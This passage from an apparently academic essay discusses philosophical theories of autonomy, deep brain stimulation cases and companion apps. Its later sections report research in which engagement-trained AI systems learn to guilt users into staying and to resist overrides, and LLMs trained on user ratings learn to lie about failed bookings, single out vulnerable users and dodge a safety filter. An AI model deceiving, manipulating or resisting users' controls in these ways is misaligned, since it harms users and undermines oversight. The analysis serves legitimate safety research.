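Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, partly defends that view by dividing autonomy into operational, strategic and moral levels. A brainwashed person still carries out actions and plans ahead, so she is autonomous on the first two levels, and only her moral autonomy is in doubt. This explains why Beth would seem to be in charge of her life. It is less reassuring about overrides, because a person who plans skilfully around a goal someone else implanted will also be skilled at keeping the controls from interfering with it.

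### How the desire arose

Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy in *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976) excludes cases like Beth's. It requires a person to identify with her desire and to have come to identify with it in a way that is her own. Dworkin called the second condition procedural independence. Hypnosis, deception and subliminal suggestion violate it, and so does what the dean did to Beth.

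To apply this definition, we need to know which influences it forbids. Parents, teachers and lovers change what people want, often without offering reasons. If the forbidden influences are those that undermine autonomy, the definition is circular. If they are those that bypass reasoning, they include most of childhood, and hardly anyone has desires of her own. The endless questioning that Klenk and Hancock described also returns, because a person may judge her influences by standards she got from a manipulator.

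Dworkin later moved away from judging individual desires. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he treated autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. On this view, it matters less whether the user's fondness for the app came from outside than whether the user could still revise it.

John Christman let the person be the judge of the history. According to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a desire is a person's own if:

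1. she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to something that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose the companion app's user learns that it came to message him when his mood was low because those messages led to the longest conversations. His attachment fails the test if he is appalled and wishes he had stopped the messages, and passes if he understands this and would not have minded.

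This avoids the need for a list of forbidden influences, but it can go wrong in two ways. A violinist may be furious at the father who forced her to practise and still love the violin, and that love seems as much her own as anything in her life. Christman dealt with this in *The Politics of Persons* (2009) by asking whether the person would feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on its history, and the violinist would not.

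The more serious problem is that the influence may have changed the values a person uses to judge it. Beth might thank the brainwashers when she learns about them. Her reasoning is intact and she isn't deceiving herself, but she judges the process by the values it gave her. Likewise, the companion app's user may be touched that it noticed when he was low. If a person rejects how she acquired a desire, that is therefore stronger evidence about whether the desire is her own than her approval would be, since few manipulators would try to make their victims object.

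### Other people's part in autonomy

Relational theories of autonomy start from the fact that people learn to make choices, and keep the confidence to make them, through dealings with others. The more demanding versions hold that a person is autonomous only in certain circumstances. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), Marina Oshana argued that a person dominated by others is not autonomous, even if she is content and would endorse her situation on reflection.

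Such a theory can account for Beth's case, because the dean had the power to remake her and used it without asking. It also draws attention to facts that the companion's user may overlook because of his feelings, such as whether he still has friends who would notice a change in him. The app maker's power to alter or withdraw the companion whenever it likes is also relevant.

When others judge whether a wish is a person's own, they may tell a contented person that she is not autonomous. A nun who vows obedience submits to someone else's authority, but many people would call that vow the most considered decision of her life. A housebound man may have compared the company available to him and found a companion app the best option. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe a similar danger in rules that single out vulnerable groups of chatbot users. Labelling someone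 as fragile can be used to justify overriding that person's own account of what they need.

On a milder relational view, friends and alternatives help a person judge, and a lack of them is a reason to look more closely at whether a wish is the person's own. This seems the better use of the relational idea, because a regulator could then forbid apps to isolate people and would not have to claim that isolated people have no wishes of their own.

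### Desires that adapt to what is available

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this an adaptive preference, where a person stops wanting what she cannot have and does not notice the change. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to like what one has, as a Stoic might, and from learning through experience. Someone who has lived in both the town and the country and prefers the country will probably still prefer it when a flat in town becomes available, whereas the fox is likely to want the grapes again if they come within reach.

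If the companion app's user says he would rather talk to it than to people, it matters whether people still call him. His preference may have adapted to evenings alone, some of which the app caused. His response to a few invitations would be a more informative check than a long discussion of his motives.

However, a preference can adapt to circumstances and still be the person's own. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, argues that people who adjust their goals to a disorder do not lose their autonomy, because if they did, almost nobody would count as autonomous. A pianist who develops arthritis and takes up composing may flourish, and it would be insulting to treat the composing as a symptom.

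Defenders of persuasive technology can also point out that every desire has outside causes. Nobody chooses their parents, their first language or the books they come across as a child, and all of these shape what they want. Good teachers cause desires too, so if causing a desire were enough to put the app at fault, they would also be at fault.

Causing a desire is not wrong in itself. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina gives the example of someone who texts a friend an invitation to go running because the friend has said that running alone is no fun. The sender's reasons are open and serve a goal the friend already has. Building on Klenk's account of carelessness, Farina counts an influence as manipulation when an injustice, such as concealing the reasons for the influence, produces feelings or desires that the person would not otherwise have had.

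The teacher and the companion app also differ in how they affect a person's ability to judge their influence. A pupil who learns to love chess from a good teacher becomes better at judging both chess and teachers, and may end up preferring bridge. The app selects whatever makes its user stay, and if it succeeds, he can lose the friendships and free evenings with which he might have compared it. The shaping is objectionable more because it removes his basis for judging the app than because his wish came from outside.

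### Mania with movement, or calm without it

A device that acts directly on mood is a harder test for these theories. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. Doctors use it widely for Parkinson's disease and more rarely for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They can adjust the strength of the pulses from outside the body, which can change the patient's movement, mood or judgment.

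*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure involved in movement, he went into hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed, and no setting controlled those symptoms without causing mania.

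He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. When he was not being stimulated, the doctors judged him competent to decide. In that condition he chose the mania, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

The main argument for letting him decide without stimulation is that he could understand and weigh both futures only then, because he was manic under stimulation. Dworkin's condition also counts against any preference produced directly by the stimulation. But he was not neutral without stimulation either. He was bedridden, and someone in that position might accept nearly anything to be able to walk. His illness influenced his choice when the device was off and the device influenced it when it was on, so the doctors could not have asked him at a time when he was free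 of both influences.

The bedridden state was still the right one for making the choice. His immobility gave him a reason for his choice, because he wanted to escape it, but it did not stop him from seeing the drawbacks of the alternative. The mania damaged his ability to weigh reasons. Schermer's point about adapting to illness also supports this, because a wish that grows out of a disability can be the patient's own.

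Frankfurt's theory gives a strange result here, because the calm man wholeheartedly chose a condition in which he could no longer reflect properly on his desires. His choice resembles Ulysses's, except that Ulysses accepted an hour of restraint to protect his judgment, while this patient gave up his judgment to regain his freedom of movement. It would have been wise to ask him again at intervals with the stimulation turned down, since he might have come to regret his choice.

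Philosophers disagree about what the patient was choosing. Richter reports that Felicitas Kraemer thinks the case is more about authenticity, or being oneself, than autonomy, while Walter Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter points out that Kraemer's reading rests on what a single patient said. His choice could also be explained more simply by his wanting to get out of bed.

He also could not have changed the setting himself. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that patients can stop taking a pill at once or ignore a therapist's advice, but they depend largely on a doctor to adjust a stimulator.

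### A patient who asked to be happier

Nautilus also describes a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety, whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After a battery change in Tübingen, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
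| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the patient asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall. The patient gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

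His request does well on most of the tests. He made it at a setting that both men had accepted as ordinary, he had experienced the alternative, and he knew exactly what would cause the extra happiness. The main doubt is whether he was remembering the high of the day before, much as a gambler remembers a win.

Schermer analyses the case of a woman with OCD whose stimulation had not reduced her compulsions but had suddenly made her very happy. While in this state, she begged her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the settings alone. Denys switched the device off because he believed a doctor's job was to treat her complaints, not to make her happy.

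Schermer thinks the woman's wish could have been autonomous. Following the philosopher David DeGrazia and others, Schermer holds that a change in someone's outlook is authentic if the person understands how it happened and approves of it afterwards. Approval both with the device on and with it off would be reassuring but is not required. In an earlier work that Schermer cites, however, a change of personality counts as authentic only if the patient approved of it beforehand.

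Approval afterwards seems too weak a test for a device that lifts mood, because a happy person is inclined to approve of things. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015) reports that seven of 18 patients had about two days of unusually high spirits after a change of settings. Most of the seven enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, though two found them a bit too much. Requiring approval beforehand is too strict, since people often cannot imagine a state they have never been in. It is better to ask the person in both states, which is sometimes easy because a change of settings can alter mood quickly. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes a filmed session in which a calm patient became ecstatic as soon as his doctors added a second point of stimulation, and was relatively calm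 again once they restored the usual settings.

A doctor need not agree to a request just because it is autonomous. Schermer argues that respect for autonomy lets patients refuse treatment but does not entitle them to any treatment they want. Similarly, with overrides in general, a person has a stronger claim to stop an influence than to get more of it. The companion app's user needs no good reason to silence it, but its maker may decline his request to make it more possessive.

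Synofzik and his colleagues compared the refusal to the way doctors set a heart pacemaker. The comparison is weak, since patients know far more about their moods than about their heartbeats. The case of the woman with the pain electrode is a better argument for some outside restraint. The doctors could have raised this patient's setting slightly for a fixed number of weeks, then returned it to the old level for a review. That might have respected his knowledge of himself without relying on it completely, and might have kept him coming to his appointments.

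### How much control patients want

Closed-loop, or adaptive, stimulators adjust their own current, a decision doctors used to make. Goering, Klein and colleagues, in *Staying in the Loop* (2017), warn that this may take patients "out of the loop" in matters people usually regard as under their own control. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), 57% of the device researchers interviewed also raised questions of autonomy and control. One suggested that patients would mind more about a device that adjusted mood than one that adjusted tremor, because a mood, unlike a tremor, feels like part of oneself rather than a malfunction.

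Patients seem to want less manual control than these worries imply. Klein and colleagues asked people with ordinary stimulators for depression or OCD about closed-loop devices, in focus groups with eight participants and interviews with seven. Most would have been uncomfortable with sole or primary control of the settings and preferred to leave them to the clinical team.

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before they received ordinary, non-adaptive stimulators until six months after surgery. Patients wanted less control over the settings as time passed, though the researchers had expected them to want more. The share who gave reasons for having no control beyond an on/off switch rose from 54% to 77%, while the share who gave reasons for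 having primary control fell from 49% to 31%. Many gave both kinds of reason. Patients also came to feel more in control of their lives.

Merner and colleagues attribute much of the change to trust in the medical team. If they are right, the change fits a milder relational view of autonomy, in which people can govern their lives partly by choosing whom to rely on. But the patients may instead be like Elster's fox. They could only switch the device on or off, so perhaps they stopped wanting more control because nobody offered it. Before surgery, several had described the on/off switch as no control, but by the end they described it as primary control, which looks more like adjusting to the switch than learning about it. Giving a random half of patients a dial with a safe range would show which explanation is right.

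*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) reports something closer to an informed choice, because its patients had tried both options, unlike the fox or the companion's user. Eight patients spent two weeks on continuous stimulation and two on adaptive stimulation, and six then chose to stay on the adaptive kind. Only three of the eight had improved measurably as individuals in both well-being and movement, so at least three of the six had some other reason for their choice. The patients knew which mode they were in, and novelty may have made the adaptive one more appealing.

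None of this shows what patients will want from devices that adjust mood. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025), closed-loop stimulation for major depression was still in a clinical trial. The trial will compare it with stimulation on a fixed schedule, without telling patients which they are receiving. Asking them at each stage how much control they want would add little to the trial's cost.

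### One word in a thousand

Software changes mood much less directly. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the best-known attempt to measure software's effect on mood, an experiment on Facebook. For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 people. Some people saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words.

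People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words, a drop of about one word in a thousand. The largest effects in the experiment were about 0.02 of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the affected group would score lower than one from the comparison group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

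It is hard to believe that anyone in Kramer and colleagues' experiment lost their autonomy over one word in a thousand. The researchers correctly pointed out that a tiny effect on each person can add up to a great many emotional posts on a platform as large as Facebook, but autonomy belongs to individuals. The word counts may not even reflect moods, because people might avoid cheerful language when their friends sound gloomy.

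Many people were angry when they found out, and the journal published a note of concern about informed consent and the chance to opt out. Their anger was reasonable even though the effect was small, because Facebook had tried to alter people's emotions without asking them, and they could not override an experiment they did not know about. We also can't infer much from the result about the late-night companion, which writes to one person at a time and has months to learn what affects him.

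### When the software disagrees about a feeling

A companion app infers that its user is feeling low and writes, "You seem sad tonight." He replies that he is fine. Either the inference or his reply is wrong, and the app's next message depends on which one it uses.

Farina divides the dangers of emotion recognition into knowing too little and knowing too much. A system that knows too little misreads people, and this happens easily even with an accurate detector. Suppose that the user is low on 10 evenings in 100, and that the app correctly flags 9 of them but also flags 9 of the other 90. Half of its flags are then wrong. Suppose too that he says he is fine on 40% of his low evenings and 95% of the others, whether or not the app has flagged them. When the app flags a low mood and he denies it, the chance that he really is low is

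(9 × 0.40) ÷ (9 × 0.40 + 9 × 0.95) = 3.6 ÷ 12.15 ≈ 30%

If the app always trusted its detector over his word, it would be wrong in about seven out of ten of these disputes. The detector would be right in the other three, and some people do deny feelings that are obvious to everyone else.

Better detectors would reduce the errors but lead to Farina's second danger. People use their emotions when they examine their values and decide what to do, so a system that can predict and induce those emotions can interfere with that examination, and Farina concludes that it can therefore restrict autonomy. Music and good company also affect how people feel while they deliberate, so the argument needs a limit. It is most convincing when the system picks the emotion for its effect on the decision, for example by making a user feel guilty just as he is about to leave.

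A system that interprets emotions can dismiss a user's override as a sign of his emotional state. If he asks for a quiet week and the app decides that he is withdrawing because he is depressed, it treats his request as a reason to send more messages and each further refusal as confirmation of the diagnosis. The app can avoid this only by following his instruction, even when the instruction doesn't settle how he feels. An exception for signs of immediate danger is sensible, but it should direct him to a helpline, not to a longer chat with the app.

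Xu and colleagues propose that systems respond to a situation as it appears in the conversation, without classifying the user, and drop the assessment when the situation ends. This would keep an app from treating someone differently for years because of one bad month. They also warn against making every reply colder, since a system that withdraws can hurt a person in distress. Under their framework, the system still decides which situation the user is in, so the user needs a way to see and correct that judgment.

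### Overrides that would satisfy each theory

The theories call for different things from an override, and an app could provide most of them.

| Theory | What the override needs | In the late-night companion |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: endorsement | A way to act on wishes about one's wishes | The user can record that he would rather not look forward to the messages, and the app then sends fewer |
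| Dworkin: procedural independence | A choice made away from the influence | The app stays silent for some weeks before he decides |
| Christman: history | An account of how the desire arose | He can see when the app wrote, what it had inferred and which messages kept him longest |
| Relational views | Other people and real alternatives | He can involve a friend in the decision, and the app never discourages him from going out |
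| Elster: adaptive preferences | Experience of the other options | He decides after some evenings with other people |

A choice made away from the influence is the most useful check, because it also helps with endorsement, history and adaptation. But a break is not a neutral state, and neither was the Parkinson's patient's calm one. On the second night without the companion, the user will probably miss it badly, and his answer then would mostly reflect withdrawal. After a month, he may have forgotten what he valued about it.

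It would be better to ask him several times, before he starts, while he is using the app, and some weeks into a break. If he gives the same answer each time, there is little reason to doubt that it is his own. If his answers conflict, the app could keep its unprompted messages off until he has lived for a while both with and without them, then follow his decision and set a date to ask again. He would then be choosing from experience of both options, as did the six patients who chose adaptive stimulation after trying both kinds.

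No procedure of this kind can help someone like Beth, whose new values would survive any break. An earlier answer would also reveal little when the app has created a wish from nothing, the case that Saghai's test could not cover. If the user had written a note at the start about how he wanted to spend his evenings, he could at least compare it with his present life, though he might still decide that he had changed for the better.

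The companion should not be the one to ask him, because after three months the app can identify which wording is likely to get the answer its maker wants.

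## Why a system may learn to prevent overrides

A companion app whose maker rewards it for minutes of conversation may work against its user's controls, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Those minutes stop when a user deletes the app or blocks its messages. Training and product tests that favour more minutes will therefore tend to favour whatever makes users less likely to do either.

### Earning less to last longer

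Suppose a system earns 10 points on each day that someone uses it. Every day there is a 5% chance that the user overrides it permanently, after which it earns nothing. Later points count for slightly less, so each day's points are worth 0.99 times as much as the previous day's. Let *r* be the daily earnings, *p* the daily chance of an override and γ the discount. The system's long-run value *V* is what it earns today plus the discounted value of carrying on tomorrow, if it can:

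*V* = *r* + γ(1 − *p*)*V*, so *V* = *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

For this system, the value is

10 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 168

A second version spends part of each conversation making users feel guilty about leaving, much like the companion apps that answer a goodbye with a plea. It earns only 8 points a day, but the chance of an override falls to 2%:

8 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 268

The average user now stays for 50 days instead of 20, which more than makes up for the lower daily earnings. The second version could earn as little as 5.1 points a day and still earn more in total than the first.

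A system can learn to prevent overrides without any wish to survive, because the version that discourages people from leaving scores higher than the one that doesn't. A training process that compares long-run totals will select that version. So will a product team that runs both for a few months and compares minutes of use, even if nobody on the team notices why it scores higher.

The preference depends on how much weight future points get. If only today's points count, 10 is higher than 8 and the pleading disappears. With these numbers, the second version scores higher once the daily discount factor is above about 0.91.

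Some ways of avoiding overrides are harmless. A companion that stays quiet at night when asked may also keep its users longer, because they have less to complain about. But the formula gives 268 whether the 2% comes from contented users, guilty users or a menu that users can't find, so the score alone does not favour the honest method.

### Crediting the system for lost earnings

One proposed remedy changes the scoring so that an override costs the system nothing. AI safety researchers call this indifference. Whenever a user overrides the system, the training process credits it with the points it would have gone on earning. The two versions are then worth

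10 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 and 8 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 800

and the preference reverses. Giving up two points a day to prevent overrides is now a pure loss.

The credit has to be accurate, which is difficult because nobody observes what the system would have earned if the user had not overridden it. Too little credit leaves the system some reason to prevent overrides, while too much rewards it for provoking them, perhaps by being irritating. Even exact credit gives the system no reason to keep the control working. If an update accidentally broke the off switch, the system's score would not change, so training would not correct the fault.

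The company is not indifferent either, because the credit exists only in the training process and does not replace the revenue lost when a user cancels a subscription. If managers choose between trained versions by revenue, they bring back the preference that the credit removed.

Indifference also leaves the system with a reason to change what people want. Suppose a third version earns 8 points a day for 30 days while it builds up a user's attachment, then 15 a day because he talks for longer. The chance of an override stays at 5% throughout.

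| Version | Value without the credit | Value with the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Serves existing wishes, 10 a day | 168 | 1,000 |
| Builds attachment, 8 a day for 30 days, then 15 | 153 | 1,318 |

Building attachment is not worthwhile for the system without the credit, because about four in five users have overridden the system before the 30 days are up. The credit makes it well worthwhile by removing the risk that the system loses what it put into building attachment. Other numbers would give other results, but the credit never penalises a system for changing its users' wishes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for this kind of shaping, in which a system appears to serve a person's wishes after gradually moving them towards its own objective.

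### When the system can change how people judge it

A system that can change people's wishes can also change how they rate it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. Models of a machine's decisions usually score every step with a single fixed reward function, as the expected-reward formula for the late-night companion does. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including anything that affects how they judge the system, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each action the system takes can change both the outside situation and θ.

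In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but afterwards he would want it always to, so no course of action is best by both standards.

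The designer therefore has to decide whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and several fail in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then dislike that life.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | How it can fail |
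|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later ratings outweigh his first |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even if it looks only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown, and it pushes Derek into a life he dislikes |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It cannot help people improve on that course, and it can still push Derek |
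| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their wishes develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | It favours clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
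| Unambiguous benefit | All the states of mind the person could reach, none of which may be worse off than if the system did nothing | One objection can rule out everything except doing nothing |

The first two objectives resemble methods in wide use. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks use something close to real-time reward. Standard training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies after reading them, is close to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain sycophancy. If only the reader's opinion at the end counts, a model can earn the same reward by changing that opinion as by giving a reply that deserves it.

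Shortening the system's horizon does not reliably solve the problem shown by the pleading companion. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence and discourages others that reduce reward at first, but it also leaves later harm out of the system's calculations. For example, clickbait gets the next click at the expense of the user's trust. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

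They also prove a result about the opposite danger in simple cases with two possible states of mind, where the influence cannot be reversed. If the person's average ratings would be higher after the influence than they could ever be without it, a system that adds up real-time ratings will have an incentive to influence the person once its horizon is long enough.

The cautious objectives at least protect Bob, since most people would want the system to leave him alone. But the same numbers could describe a man who dreads learning to swim and loves it once he can, and doing nothing would then look like a failure to help. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in their example seem desirable. A formula that contains only the ratings cannot distinguish a swimming teacher from a recruiter for a conspiracy, because the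 ratings do not record how the change came about or whether the person can still judge it.

Bob could supply some of the missing information by saying in advance that he would welcome help with swimming but not with conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent people's wishes about how their own wishes should change, and suggest adding them. A limit that a user sets beforehand is a crude version of such a wish. It faces the same difficulty as in their example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget the rule. If the assistant had been soothing her worries about her health in the meantime, because that kept her satisfied, her second instruction deserves less weight than if she had changed her mind on her own.

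The cautious objectives also need a baseline, meaning what the person would have been like if the system had done nothing. A company could withhold the companion app from a random group to learn how people develop without it on average, but it could not tell how this particular man would have spent the past three months.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that helpful systems may still be possible. People manage to help friends whose wishes are changing without a theory of which wishes count, and systems might reach similarly acceptable compromises. That hope is reasonable if a system's maker mainly wants to help, but Carroll and colleagues note that commercial pressure often conflicts with users' well-being.

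### Training on users' approval

In 2024 it was still unclear whether language models would find such strategies in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained Llama on the positive and negative ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

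| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a problem, as with a therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A user who went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
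| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned it too.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The objective leads to this because treating the two groups differently earns the most approval overall. This selective behaviour also makes the problem hard to find. A tester who tried the model as 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no vulnerable ones.

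The researchers tried two safeguards, and both helped less than they expected. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of it in some runs. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

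Williams and colleagues wrote the rules their simulated users followed when giving approval, and they acknowledge that some were unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do so. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also relied on simulated audiences, raises a further doubt, because real users can check facts elsewhere and punish a model for inventing them, which might reduce the harm.

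*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later account from industry, suggests that approval from real users has related faults. It describes training chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers built models to predict whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, but found these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to reward flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users tended not to rate a reply until they had a concrete answer.

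The developers still use the predictions as extra scores when they rank several candidate replies and choose the best for training. This pushes the system towards approval, though less strongly than optimising for approval directly would.

One practical reason for using ratings and continued use as training signals is that they are plentiful and arrive within seconds. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' well-being, points out that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and find them difficult to turn into training data. The companion's maker learns within a minute whether a message got a reply, but it might never learn that the user lost his job six months later.

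### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems among real users. Most of their data came from the lead author's company, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without people reading the transcripts. They looked for conversations that could leave someone "disempowered", meaning that the person holds false beliefs, makes moral judgments that are not really their own, or acts in ways that do not fit their values.

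| Distortion | What creates the risk | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant supports false or doubtful beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
| Value judgment | The user hands moral judgments to the assistant | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Action | The user hands over decisions that involve their values | The user lets it decide matters across most of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |

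Severe cases are rare, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would still be 76,000. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, such as a user who regularly asks whether they are a good person, the rate depended heavily on the subject. It was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health or society, and below 1% for software development.

These figures measure risk, because a single transcript rarely shows whether someone acted on a false belief. Direct signs of harm were rarer. The user had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken an action that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then immediately regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly continued to believe them.

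The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that still allows mild cases to be rated moderate. Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people with ordinary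 complaints may have stopped leaving ratings as the models made fewer simple mistakes, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample. Personal subjects did become more common, but risk also rose within them, so the change in subjects cannot explain the whole trend.

The riskier conversations also received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three distortions. Approval was above average too where there were signs that a user had actually come to believe something false. It was well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own, presumably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Approval ratings therefore seem to reveal harm to a company only when users recognise it themselves.

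None of this shows that approval caused the behaviour. Nobody randomly assigned people to riskier replies, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for a script may simply be pleased to get one. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to others. Patients with brain stimulators, whom nobody had trained to defer, also often preferred to leave the settings to their doctors.

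Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to choose one. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average answer, so the model did not push Claude towards such replies, as raw thumbs-up data might have, or away from them. The prompts were artificial and the classifier was noisy, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

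### Putting a price on contradicting people

A different approach is to include the user's right to disagree in the system's objective. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim (2026) proposes affective sovereignty, the right of people to remain the final interpreters of their own emotions. Kim had the idea after meeting a job candidate whom an automated interview had marked down for low enthusiasm. The candidate had been nervous, and restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score.

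Kim's model gives an emotion-reading system three costs to keep low. In simplified form,

risk = prediction loss + *w* × override cost + *m* × manipulation penalty

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for a wrong reading. The override cost applies when the system contradicts what the user reports feeling, so "override" here means the system overriding the user, the opposite of its usual meaning in this subject. The manipulation penalty applies when the system uses coercion or deception to influence the user's emotions. The weights *w* and *m* set how much these last two terms count. When the system is unsure, or when an action would go against the user's stated preferences, it should ask the user to confirm, correct or reject its reading.

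Suppose the companion's user replies that he is fine, but the app calculates a 70% chance that he is low. The penalty is 1 for a wrong reading and 0.4 for asking again, because it interrupts him, and there is no manipulation. Taking him at his word has an expected penalty of 0.7. Treating him as low has an expected penalty of 0.3 for the chance of error, plus *w* for contradicting him. If *w* is 0.05, that total is 0.35, the lowest of the three, so the app treats him as low. If *w* is 0.2, the total is 0.5, so the app asks again.

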